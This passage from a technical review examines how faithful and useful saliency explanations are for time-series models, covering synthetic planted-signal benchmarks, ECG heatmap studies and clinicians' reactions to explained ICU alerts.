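With synthetic data, the researcher decides where the evidence lies and can check whether the explanation highlights it. In 2020, Ismail and colleagues designed a test of this kind for time series that later studies followed. Each synthetic case was a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps, filled with random values from noise or another process. They chose a group of cells, typically a box, then added a constant to those cells in cases of one class and subtracted it in cases of the other. They created 70 datasets by varying the box and the background. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer models on these datasets and reported results for the models with an accuracy above 95%.

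Researchers using synthetic data measured precision, roughly the share of the saliency that fell on informative cells, and recall, the share of the informative cells that the method identified. For removal tests, they replaced cells with fresh values from the background process they had written to generate the data. This largely avoids giving the model strange inputs, but it isn't possible with real patients because the process that generates their data is unknown.

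Many methods found the right time step but not the right measurement within it. When a time step contained the planted signal, nearly all 50 features in that step received high scores, whether or not they were informative. In a heatmap of an intensive-care record, every measurement at 3 a.m. would be highlighted even if only lactate mattered. The type of model affected the results more than the choice of explanation method. For the LSTM, a common recurrent network, removing the highest-scored input values hurt performance about as much as removing values at random.

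Ismail and colleagues also found that a steep fall in accuracy did not reliably show that a method had located the planted cells. The methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the question of when from the question of which measurement:

1. Blank out all measurements at one time step, recompute the whole explanation and add up how much its scores change. The total is that moment's relevance. Repeat for every time step.
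2. At each moment whose relevance passes a threshold, blank out one measurement at a time and add up the changes in the same way. Multiply the result by the relevance of the moment.

With the plain gradient on a convolutional network, this procedure raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a box in a fixed position and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving box. Both scores are still far below 1, which is perfect. The procedure also takes much more computation. If ten of the 50 moments pass the threshold, it needs 550 further explanations for a single case. Because it adds up changes in the explanation and not in the model's output, it depends on the original explanation giving a reasonable indication of which moments matter.

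Planting a signal establishes where the information is, but not which information the model uses. A model can reach 95% accuracy from half of the box, and a faithful explanation would then miss the other half. To address this, Sarpong and Commey recommend a protocol from text classification in which researchers plant a shortcut, confirm that the trained model uses it, and only then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top.

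In 2025, Baer and colleagues compared removal tests with tests that use planted signals. They hid one stretch of signal in noise 150 time steps long and gave the two classes signals of different strength or length. Across two networks and three explanation methods, the explanations located the stronger or longer signal better in seven of eight such datasets. The degradation score from the removal test often disagreed with the location score about which class had the better explanations, and the two scores were only weakly correlated. A good removal result therefore did not reliably mean that the explanation had found the signal, even when there was only one and its location was known.

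### When one reading predicts the next

In heart rates and account balances, each value largely determines the next, so it is hard to tell which of two neighbouring readings is responsible for a model's output. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) studies this problem using three toy forecasting models with known formulas. It concerns global explanations, which give each input one score for a whole dataset. Let $x_1$ be the earlier reading and $x_2$ the later one, with $x_2$ equal to $\delta x_1$ plus noise.

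| Model | Does it use the earlier reading? | Score of $x_1$ from integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta x_2$ | No | 0.00 |
| $\beta x_2+\gamma x_1$ | Yes | 0.40 |
| $\beta x_2+\gamma(x_2-\delta x_1)$, on data without noise | Disputed | 0.20 |

In the third case, $x_2$ equals $\delta x_1$ exactly, so the bracket is always zero and the model makes the same forecasts as the first model. The paper therefore counts any credit for $x_1$ as an error. None of the eight methods it tested was right on all three models by this standard.

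The result is less damaging than the title suggests. Six of the eight methods, including KernelSHAP and all four gradient methods, handled the first two models correctly, even though the readings were correlated. All eight failed on the third, but whether that counts as failure depends on how one defines when an input deserves credit. The formula contains $x_1$, so changing $x_1$ alone would change the forecast, although such data never occur. Under the paper's rule, an input deserves no credit if the forecast is independent of it once the other inputs are known. By that rule $x_2$ deserves none either, because $x_1$ determines its value, and no input is left to explain the forecast. The paper argues more convincingly that removal tests are necessary but insufficient, since an explanation can pass one and still divide the credit wrongly between neighbouring readings.

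Some developers avoid post-hoc explanations by making the scores part of the model's calculation. In *AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the output for each class is a sum of one term per stretch of signal, so the terms always add up to what the model computed. Xie and colleagues point out that such a model may still rely on background noise, which the explanation will then accurately show, and they test for this with planted distractors. Each term also depends partly on an average over the whole series, so a large term does not prove that the evidence lies within its own stretch.

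### Changing the input slightly

Monitoring software usually cuts a long recording into overlapping windows, so the model processes the same heartbeat several times in different positions. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether a signal's explanation stays the same when its position changes. In five datasets, one of them of ECGs, they placed each signal at the start, middle or end of a longer frame, beside three rows of noise. They compared how the explanations ranked the time steps of the real signal, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

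On the ECG data, integrated gradients scored 0.95 with an LSTM, 0.32 with a transformer and 0.13 with a convolutional network. The LSTM looks excellent until one checks where its scores lie. Balestra and colleagues found that its explanations piled up on the last few time steps regardless of the signal. Their power-demand data show how far consistency and location can diverge:

| Model and method | Kendall's τ between positions | Share of the real signal among the top-scored cells |
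|---|---|---|
| LSTM, feature permutation | 0.94 | 0 to 4% |
| Transformer, feature ablation | −0.05 | 83 to 93% |

The signal filled only 15% of the frame, so the transformer's explanations located it well, but their ranking of moments within it was no better than random. A reader of such a heatmap could trust the broad highlighted region but not its brightest point. This result comes from one dataset and one method. The comparison also did not require the model's output to stay the same between positions, so some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the model's behavior.

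Balestra and colleagues also swapped the row that held the signal with a row of noise. Row order has no meaning, so the scores should move with the signal. The scores often did not do so for the convolutional and transformer models. However, the researchers trained a separate model for each arrangement, and two models can legitimately rely on different parts of the same signal.

Researchers have also looked for the worst case by constructing tiny changes to photographs that transform the heatmap but barely change the model's output. This can happen because the output of many networks forms a surface of flat pieces joined at edges, like a cut gemstone. Crossing an edge barely changes the output but abruptly changes the slope, and gradient methods compute the heatmap from that slope.

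The way a signal is presented to the model can also affect how stable its explanations are. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two identical networks on pictures of single heartbeats, one with a plain trace and one with colour filling the area under the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. On ECGs from people with epilepsy, all eight explanation methods were more stable under small perturbations with colour. The gain was large for several gradient methods and negligible for occlusion and Grad-CAM. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the output among the inputs, was unstable with both versions, with a median similarity of at most 0.01 between repeated explanations.

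The colour model was also much better at detecting at-risk beats. At the first visit, it found 85 of the 125 on which Hutchinson and colleagues compared explanations, while the plain model found 23. Part of the difference between their explanations may therefore come from how well each model performed the task. The colours also encode the clinical rule that defined "at risk". Still, the study shows that a stability figure applies to a specific combination of model, input format and method, so a vendor can't simply quote one from a paper about another product.

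### From many cases to one

The favourable evidence comes mainly from forecasting. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) reports deletion and insertion tests on a network that predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90. For 30 series drawn at random from 174,685, the explanation's ranking of the inputs outperformed a random ranking by an average of 0.217 in the deletion test and 0.271 in the insertion test. Gaps of this size would rarely arise by chance, and they persisted across five repetitions with different reference samples.

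Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, also found that established methods usually beat random scores. A forecast passed their test if replacing the highest-scored past values changed it noticeably, and clearly more than replacing random or low-scored values did. Integrated gradients passed for 49 to 84% of the forecast steps, depending on the dataset, and random scores for 7 to 17%. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, ranged from 99% on industrial data to 44% on epidemiological data, where integrated gradients reached 76%. Li and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, also tested their own method, which came first or joint first on three of the four datasets. No method was best on all four, so a deployer would need results on its own data.

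Such averages don't show whether the explanation for one patient or one account is good. In Kechyn's study, the standard deviation between series was 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion, at least as large as the average gap. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the explanation would have done worse than random order (a gap below zero) for about 18% of series on deletion and about 27% on insertion. The true shares could differ, since 30 series are too few to establish the shape of the curve. Kechyn states that the result holds for the method across a population and does not mean that every series has an equally good explanation.

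Beating a random order is weak evidence for the explanation, because a fixed rule such as "most recent days first" might beat it too. The test also appears to rank individual days by their SHAP scores, whereas the contributions a planner would read, such as "recent trend" or "promotion", come from a separate calculation that restores groups of inputs in a fixed order. A good result for the daily scores therefore may not hold for the groups.

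Unlike a drug trial, a removal test can be run on an individual case, because it needs only the model and the recording. Software could compute the deletion curve for a patient's ECG and warn the reader when the heatmap's ranking does no better than a random order. The warning would depend on the values used to replace the removed data, and it would not show whether the diagnosis is right, but it would be more relevant to the patient than an average over other people.

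### Why the metrics disagree, and what to report

Sarpong and Commey cite research in which the explanation method that ranked highest on one faithfulness metric often ranked lowest on another. Part of the reason is that the metrics reward different things. Deletion depends only on the order of the scores. Infidelity, another common metric, depends on their size: it is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. Returning to the patient with 10 extra points, compare two explanations, with infidelity computed for replacing one measurement at a time:

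| | Lactate | Blood pressure | Heart rate | Temperature | Deletion gap (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | | |
| Explanation A | 4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.00 | 4.7 |
| Explanation B | 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.2 |

Explanation A scores better on the deletion test, even though it rates temperature, which has no effect, almost as important as lactate. Explanation B puts two measurements of similar importance in the wrong order but is far more informative about how much each measurement matters. The two are equally good for a doctor who reads only the top item. Metrics can also disagree because of the replacement values, the size of the perturbation and the mix of classes, so a developer who tries several metrics and publishes one can make most methods look good.

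Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist to limit this freedom. A study should state the model and the exact output explained; what counts as one input and how the display alters the scores; the reference input; how the method treats a missing input; its path or sampling scheme; which mathematical properties it guarantees; and its approximation error and random seeds. It should then give the result of a scrambling test, at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that could apply. They offer this as a proposal, not as an agreed standard. For time series, the studies above suggest some additions:

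| Test | What to publish with the result |
|---|---|
| Removal or restoration | Replacement values; a simple fixed order as well as a random one; results by class; the spread between cases |
| Scrambled weights | Which layers; several seeds; a similarity measure based on ranks or top-scored cells |
| Planted signal | Evidence that the model uses it; separate scores for the moment and the measurement |
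| Slight change to the input | The kind and size of the change; how far the output moved; where the stable scores lie |

Such a report can fit in one paragraph, as in Sarpong and Commey's worked example of a model that predicts loan defaults from 14 columns of data. They name the 1,000 reference records, give the scrambling and infidelity results, and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the scores understate their joint effect. A credit analyst who saw "income" near the top of a list could use that warning without running any test.

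## What have reviews of ECG heatmaps found?

Few researchers who use explanation methods on heart data ask clinicians to judge the explanations. Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, searched four databases up to August 2023. They found 213 papers that applied explanation methods to heart data, most often ECGs and health records, and sorted them by how the researchers had evaluated the explanations.

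| How the authors evaluated the explanations | Papers |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 92 |
| By comparing them with earlier publications | 79 |
| With a computed measure, such as a removal test | 27 |
| By asking clinicians or other experts | 23 |

Eight papers count twice because they used two approaches. About one paper in nine, 23 in total, consulted experts. Of these 23, eleven do not give the number of experts, four consulted only one, and only three report the experts' years of experience. Seven of the 23 worked at least partly with ECGs. Of those seven, one consulted four experts, two consulted one each, and four do not give a number.

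Nearly all the evaluations supported the explanations. Experts agreed fully with the explanations in 11 papers and partly in the other 12. In the whole review, Salih and colleagues found only one paper whose explanation contradicted the evidence its authors compared it with. They suggest that conditions such as heart failure have so many contributing factors that quite different explanations can all match what is known. Authors can also choose which earlier findings to cite. Because almost every explanation passes these checks, passing is weak evidence for any of them, and the studies that report failures are more informative.

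Those studies also mention the R wave and the PR interval. The R wave is the tall upward spike within the QRS complex, and its tip, the R peak, is often the highest point of the beat. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and shows how long the electrical signal takes to travel from the upper chambers to the main ones. Of the twelve leads, V1 to V6 come from electrodes across the chest, and the other six, including leads I and aVL, come from electrodes on the limbs.

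### When doctors cannot do the task themselves

Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, trained a network to predict a patient's sex from a ten-second ECG. The network was right for 74% of 2,203 test recordings. They used Grad-CAM to make heatmaps for 919 correct predictions, then asked two physicians to look for the features that the network relied on. The physicians worked in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology, not cardiology. Each wrote an assessment of the heatmaps for the 15 normal ECGs that the network had classified with the most certainty, without knowing the patients' sex. The two physicians then agreed on a joint view.

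Neither physician could find a feature of the trace that consistently matched the highlighted areas. They had expected the colour to fall on the same part of each QRS complex, but it usually did not, and their confidence in the network fell. They also asked for the predicted probabilities and the make-up of the training data, which a heatmap does not show.

Doctors do not know how to tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so the physicians could not say whether a highlighted wave was the right one. They could still check whether the colour followed a pattern from beat to beat, and whether it fell on noise. They could also compare the heatmaps with those from an earlier study, in which the same method had highlighted the downslope of the R wave. The new heatmaps did not consistently highlight it. The heatmaps in the two studies came from different networks, which may have relied on different features,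 so neither result refutes the other.

A lack of pattern in the heatmaps does not show that the network was guessing. If it relied on heart rate, which differs slightly on average between men and women, no single wave would stand out. The heatmaps may also have been too coarse. The network's last convolutional layer divided the ten-second input into only five positions, each long enough for two or more heartbeats. Storås and colleagues used the layer before it for finer heatmaps, but they still suspect that the ten-second input caused the colour to spread out. They suggest training on an average heartbeat instead.

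The heatmaps also differed by sex, with 93% of the women's almost entirely dark blue, the colour for low importance, compared with 60% of the men's. The physicians guessed that the network had learned what a male ECG looks like and labelled everything else female. Another possible explanation is that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. If the software explained a single output that rises for men, the heatmaps would leave out all the evidence for "female", even if the network had used a lot of it. A reader can't tell from the heatmaps which explanation is correct.

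Storås and colleagues blame the explanation method, not the network, for the poor impression the heatmaps made. They may be correct, but they did not run a removal or scrambling test. Without one, the heatmaps could equally be accurate pictures of a network that uses the ECG in a messy way. It is also unclear whether the physicians were justified in losing confidence in a model that was correct 74% of the time on a task where guessing gives about 50%. The 15 heatmaps did not help the two physicians who reviewed them, but a study this small cannot establish whether heatmaps help physicians in general.

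When human readers can't do a task themselves, a heatmap is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as something to approve. For example, a researcher can measure the downslope of the R wave in men and women without using the network, then alter it in a recording and see whether the network's prediction changes.

### Blocked arteries

Clinicians do know how to look for a heart attack on an ECG. In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) showed three clinicians 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. A previously validated network had assessed each ECG for a heart attack caused by a blocked coronary artery. The clinicians first judged the standard ECG, then saw the heatmap and answered questions on a scale from −3 to +3.

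| Question | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the heatmap clinically relevant? | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Does it help to identify or rule out a blocked artery? | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| How confident are you in the model's prediction? | 1.71 | 0.56 |

The clinicians rated the predictions well above the heatmaps. They had already read each ECG, so they knew whether the network agreed with them, and that may have influenced their confidence more than the colours did. Their combined judgement was about as accurate as the network's, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.855 compared with 0.872. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a blocked artery gets a higher score than one without. The clinicians saw a heatmap before giving each rating, so the study can't show how much confidence the heatmaps added, if any.

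The clinicians also noticed that the heatmaps often emphasised leads I and aVL when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues think the network's design contributed to this, because some of its layers combine all twelve leads. A score assigned to one lead may partly reflect that lead's relation to the others.

This finding could mean that the heatmap missed the evidence, or that the network found evidence the clinicians overlooked. The second is plausible because a blockage that affects the lower wall of the heart often pushes the ST segment down in aVL while raising it elsewhere. To find out, someone would have to replace the ST segments in the obviously abnormal leads with normal ones and run the network again. If the probability hardly changed, the heatmap would have correctly shown that the network made little use of those leads, and the reason for that would be worth investigating.

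### Pooling explanations over many heartbeats

The clinicians in both studies looked at one recording at a time, so they could not easily tell whether a pattern in a heatmap was typical of the explanation method or peculiar to one patient. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, replaced case-by-case review with a written standard, the clinical guidelines on which part of the heartbeat to inspect for a given condition. Two cardiologists marked those regions once, and software then compared them with the explanations of many recordings.

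They trained a separate convolutional network for each of four conditions on PTB-XL, the public ECG collection that Storås and colleagues had also used. All four networks performed well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.93 and 0.99.

| Condition | What goes wrong | Region to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Atrioventricular block | The signal from the upper to the main chambers is slow or fails to arrive | PR interval |
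| Ischaemia | The heart muscle gets too little blood | ST segment |
| Right bundle branch block | The signal reaches the right main chamber late | QRS complex |
| Left bundle branch block | The signal reaches the left main chamber late | QRS complex |

The PR interval and the ST segment are nearly flat, while the QRS complex has the tallest spikes. A method that favours tall parts of the trace should therefore do well on the two bundle branch blocks and badly on the other two conditions.

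For each condition and each of 13 gradient-based explanation methods, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take the test recordings in which the network correctly found the condition, and compute an explanation for each.
2. Cut two heartbeats out of each recording and stretch or shrink them to 500 time steps.
3. Keep only the positive scores, which support the diagnosis, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and drop any below 0.05.
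4. Add up the scores over all heartbeats and leads, and calculate the percentage that falls in the marked region.

That percentage is the coverage. With $R^+_{b,l,t}$ the positive score of heartbeat $b$ in lead $l$ at time $t$, and $M_t$ equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside it,

$$\text{Cov}=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{b,l,t}M_t\,R^+_{b,l,t}}{\sum_{b,l,t}R^+_{b,l,t}}$$

A long region collects more of the scores by chance than a short one. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore also computed the coverage of random scores, $\text{Cov}_{\text{rand}}$, and rescaled the result so that chance is 0% and a perfect match is 100%:

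$$\text{NCov}=100\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}-\text{Cov}_{\text{rand}}}{100-\text{Cov}_{\text{rand}}}$$

For ischaemia, random scores had a coverage of 38.1%. LRP-ε/SIGN, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), placed 63.8% of its relevance on the ST segment, so its normalised score is (63.8 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1) = 41.5%. LRP-ε, the same method without the SIGN adjustment, placed only 4.6% there. Its normalised score is −54%, close to the lowest possible score for ischaemia, −62%.

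The table shows normalised scores for seven of the 13 methods. The last row is a control that used the height of the trace as the explanation, without running any model.

| Method | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε/SIGN | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| Gradient times sign | 47.7 | 22.8 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Gradient times input | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
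| Gradient | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 36.9 | −37.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| LRP-ε | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Trace height (control) | −33.1 | −4.8 | 42.3 | 21.5 |

Nine of the 13 methods scored below chance for at least one condition. The four exceptions were gradient times input and the three methods with the SIGN adjustment. Averaging over the four conditions hides these low scores. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, ranks sixth on average but second to last on its worst condition. A cardiologist who had checked LRP-ε on patients with bundle branch block would have repeatedly seen the colour in the right place, and would have had good reason to trust it on the next patient, even if that patient had ischaemia.

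Gumpfer and colleagues checked whether the ranking depends on where the cardiologists drew the boundaries. Moving each edge by 2% of the heartbeat made little difference. When they widened the regions by 4% at each edge, several of the poor methods rose above chance, because the ischaemia region then included part of the QRS complex. The original regions already seem wide. Random scores spread evenly over time, so their coverage of 38.1% suggests that the "ST segment" took up more than a third of the heartbeat, when about a tenth is more usual. This makes the 4.6% for LRP-ε look even worse, but it also means that high coverage shows only roughly where a method's highlighting falls.

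### Amplitude bias

The poor results for ischaemia have a common cause. Many of the methods multiply by the input value, or by its difference from a reference input, so tall parts of the trace tend to get high scores whatever the condition. Gumpfer and colleagues call this amplitude dependence and measured it as the rank correlation between the size of each score and the height of the trace at that point. The average correlation over the four conditions was 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.67 for LRP-ε and 0.57 for gradient times input, compared with 0.07 for the plain gradient. Gumpfer and colleagues point out that some of this correlation comes from the multiplication itself, because a product rises with either of its factors.

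The SIGN adjustment replaces the input value with +1 or −1, depending on whether the trace is above or below zero. Suppose a patient's R peak is 1.5 millivolts high and their ST segment is 0.2 millivolts above the resting level, compared with 1.4 and 0 in an ordinary heartbeat. Suppose also that the model's output rises by 1 for each extra millivolt at either point.

| Score | R peak | ST segment |
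|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times sign | 1 | 1 |
| Compared with an ordinary heartbeat | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Gradient times input rates the R peak 7.5 times as important as the ST segment, although the R peak is almost normal and the ST segment would worry a cardiologist. Gradient times sign rates them equally. Only the comparison with an ordinary heartbeat rates the ST segment higher.

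The first row shows the effect of setting each point to zero, and the third shows the effect of setting it to a normal value, so amplitude bias is largely another instance of the reference input problem.

A saliency method can also perform poorly even if its scores don't track the amplitude of the trace. The plain gradient's scores correlate only weakly with amplitude, but for ischaemia they were scattered across the heartbeat, and the method performed worse than chance.

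### What guideline coverage does not test

Gumpfer and colleagues say they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. They ran no removal or scrambling tests, citing the unrealistic signals that removal creates. If the ischaemia network relied mainly on the T wave, a faithful explanation would get a low coverage score.

They argue that the comparison between methods is still informative because every method explained the same network on the same recordings. They are right that the difference between 4.6% and 63.8% must therefore come from the methods. But their conclusion that the two methods cannot be tracking the network equally well holds only if both measure the same thing, and LRP-ε and its SIGN variant do not. They could both be accurate, one about the total size of each sample's effect and the other about sensitivity and direction.

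The study still gives strong evidence that most of these methods can mislead a cardiologist who reads the coloured areas as signs of ischaemia. The evidence for its recommendation that SIGN variants are more suitable for clinical use is weaker. A hospital that chose an explanation method by guideline coverage alone would get the heatmaps that look most correct. It would have to test the network first, because those heatmaps might look just as correct for a network that relied on something else.

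Coverage also misses some faults that a human reviewer would see. The marked regions apply to all twelve leads, so a method gets full credit for colouring the right moment in an uninformative lead, a kind of mismatch that Riek and colleagues' clinicians reported. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the colour reflects the shape of the waveform. For bundle branch block, the marked region covers the whole QRS complex, so credit goes both to methods that follow amplitude, which put nearly all their colour on the tip of the R wave, and to the SIGN variants, which spread it over the broad or notched complex that defines the condition.

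The results come from one network design and one collection of ECGs, and they do not cover Grad-CAM, occlusion or any disorder of rhythm.

### Explanations in clinicians' own units

Some researchers have tried to replace the coloured trace with explanations closer to how cardiologists think. Menadjiev and colleagues' method scores whole waves and can also divide a wave's score among named features, such as the height of the R wave or the width of the QRS complex. They evaluated it using computed scores for faithfulness, location, robustness and computation required, not clinicians' ratings. On single-lead ECGs, the faithfulness score was 0.83 when the test replaced a wave with a realistic generated one, but 0.37 when it used a cruder replacement.

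Named features let cardiologists apply their knowledge directly, but they also make it easy to write a convincing explanation, whether or not it is correct. *GRAIL* gives two incompatible accounts of its opening example, a single heartbeat. According to the caption, the model correctly found no hypertrophy, relying on the QRS complex even though the patient's age suggested hypertrophy. According to the main text, the model correctly found hypertrophy in this 68-year-old despite a normal QRS complex, which fits the lower thresholds that apply at older ages. One of the accounts must be a mistake, but both sound like reasonable cardiology.

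Hutchinson and colleagues add clinical knowledge to the ECG image as colours before the model processes it. The colours show whether the QT interval is dangerously long for the patient's heart rate, according to an established risk chart. This is hard to judge by eye. In one of their examples, the dangerous interval is only 66 milliseconds longer than the normal one. Earlier research had found that even people without medical training could spot a long interval with such colours. A clinician can check the colours with a ruler and the chart, without access to the model.

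The model's explanation is harder to check. With colour, seven of the eight explanation methods placed more of their scores in the QT region at the first visit, and all eight did so at the second. However, the colour fills that region, so any model that responds to colour will tend to produce such explanations. Because dangerous heartbeats were rare, the colour model raised 983 false alarms at the first visit alongside its 85 correct detections.

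A counterfactual explanation shows an altered ECG that the model classifies differently. The software in *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar recording that the model classifies as normal. It then copies short pieces of that recording into the patient's trace, about three on average, until the prediction changes from abnormal to normal. The reader sees the new trace in red beneath the original. Unlike a heatmap, this picture shows the result of an experiment on the model, since the software ran the altered recording and the output changed.

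Clinicians specialising in cardiology rated how much the counterfactuals helped make the diagnostic criteria apparent, on a scale from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The average was 3.69, with the highest rating for right bundle branch block (4.04) and the lowest for sinus bradycardia, a slow but regular heartbeat (3.11). These figures need some caution because the paper reports its numbers inconsistently. It says that seven clinicians took part but thanks nine for their answers, one of whom is also an author, and it gives the number of cases as 47 in one place and 60 in another. The clinicians did not rate heatmaps of the same ECGs, so the study can't show that they would have preferred the counterfactuals.

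For four cases, more than half of the ratings were "misleading" or "slightly misleading". In one, the borrowed pieces contained a flat line, probably from a detached electrode. In another, the altered trace no longer showed left bundle branch block but now showed atrioventricular block. The other two showed bradycardia, with a heart rate of about 50 beats a minute both before and after the change. The clinicians reasonably objected that 50 is still too slow. But the model had switched from "bradycardia" to "normal", so something other than the heart rate had affected its decision. These two explanations teach cardiology badly, but they may be the most useful in the set as evidence about the model. Li, Sencan and colleagues asked about diagnostic criteria, so an explanation could get a poor rating because it revealed a fault in the model.

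Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, also borrow from real recordings. They line up the heartbeats of the two patients and try to change as little as possible, but their final version still alters 78% of the signal on average, which leaves a reader little to focus on. The change produced the intended prediction in 81% of cases overall. The rate was 99% when the target was a heart attack but only 13% when it was hypertrophy, for which they had 23 suitable recordings to borrow from. Their method may also have its own amplitude bias, because it decides what to keep by the size of the difference between the two traces, which tends to be largest at the tall spikes, and it counts differences around the R peak double.

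The three practitioners interviewed had between 3 and more than 40 years of experience reading ECGs. All three preferred seeing one altered trace with the important parts highlighted to seeing several alternatives at once. One advised giving a brief reason in an emergency department and fuller comparisons in a specialist clinic. The practitioners became concerned when a simulated heart attack changed chest leads that did not fit any known location of the damage. They also said that some unexpected highlights drew their attention to subtle features they might have missed. Researchers could determine whether those features are signs of disease or quirks of the model by comparing them with other patients' recordings, but not from interviews alone.

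## Do explanations help clinicians judge alerts and reject wrong advice?

An explanation attached to an intensive-care alert is useful if clinicians read it correctly and then make better decisions than they would with the alert alone. Few studies measure this improvement, called the explanation's incremental benefit. Many instead record which display clinicians prefer, but the ratings of ECG heatmaps discussed earlier show that favourable opinions are weak evidence that an explanation is useful.

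### Reading a display and liking it

In an online survey, 206 clinicians compared three displays explaining a model's predictions that an intensive-care patient would soon need a breathing tube. The model was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, and used ten variables recorded over seven hours. The displays showed SHAP scores over time as bars, a heatmap or a force plot, in which each score raises or lowers the predicted risk. The clinicians answered some questions that had right answers and rated the displays. The designers chose the heatmap because clinicians thought it the most useful and the closest to the way they work.

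Questions with a right answer can show whether clinicians can find the measurement that raised the risk at a given hour, but ratings can't, because people may like a display they misread. Neither tests whether SHAP described the random forest faithfully, and an online survey doesn't show how clinicians would act on the explanations when treating a patient.

Clinicians may also prefer explanations that have little connection with the model. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, showed 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses, four explanations of a model that predicts death in hospital. (Its input is the text of admission notes, not a time series.)

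| Explanation | Where it comes from | Clinicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in prose | GPT-4, given the note and the outcome to argue for and against | First choice of 15 |
| LIME highlights | Runs of the model on altered notes | First choice of 12 |
| Similar patients | A search for the closest past cases with the predicted outcome | Least wanted for real use |
| Attention highlights | Weights inside the model | Nobody's first choice; 21 found the highlights irrelevant |

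GPT-4 never examined the model whose prediction it justified. The attention weights came from inside the model, but that doesn't make them faithful. They often highlighted words such as "of" and "with", which irritated the clinicians, but developers would want to know if the model responded to those words. Hou and Wang checked the examples beforehand to exclude obviously wrong or irrelevant content, so the survey could not show whether clinicians would have noticed such content.

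Comprehension questions can also be about the model itself. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) showed 103 students six examples of stock prices with a model's predictions drawn over them. The model repeated the previous price with some noise added. The students then had to pick its predictions from three candidates in each of four new cases, so guessing would give 33%. Students whose examples came from the INSIGHTS method, which looks for important and varied episodes, got 77% right (95% confidence interval 71 to 83%). Those whose examples came from an older selection method got 68% (62 to 74%), a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than guessing, so they had learned something true about the model from seeing its predictions, without any saliency scores.

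Eini Porat and colleagues also interviewed three intensive-care clinicians about a model that predicts heart rate. The clinicians saw examples chosen by INSIGHTS, by the older method and at random. The random examples rarely prompted any observation about the model, yet the clinicians called it good and trustworthy whichever set they saw, so their trust evidently did not depend on how much they had learned. One clinician noticed that the model gave more weight to the last three readings, which matches one of the model's settings. The clinicians still wanted a heatmap or list of important inputs for single predictions. Three interviews can't show how common that wish is, and such explanations might not improve decisions.

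### When two explanations disagree

Explanation methods sometimes disagree about the same patient. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman (2026) reports how seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units reacted to such disagreement. They looked at a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs trigger the hospital's early-warning score. Two explanation methods each listed three main factors. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that triggered the alarm, which the other method did not list. For another patient, both methods listed it, but at different ranks.

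The disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much as long as the alert was right. Twelve of the 14 described explanations as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed with everything else they knew. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. This is sensible if the decision is whether to go to the bedside, because the nurse would go to the same patient with either list.

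However, every alert in the exercise was correct, but a nurse on duty has to decide whether to believe an alert, and the listed factors are among the few things on the screen that could help. A nurse who sees "falling blood pressure" will probably take the alert more seriously than one who sees "length of stay", even if the model and the patient are the same. Rahman's finding therefore applies only to correct alerts, and clinicians' tolerance might not last through a run of false ones. The participants said that too many false alarms would destroy their trust.

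Whether an explanation names the vital sign that sets off the alarm is also a poor test of which method was right. The model could correctly predict a fall in blood pressure from an earlier rise in heart rate, and the faithful explanation would then name heart rate and look like the mistaken one.

### A high risk and a rising risk

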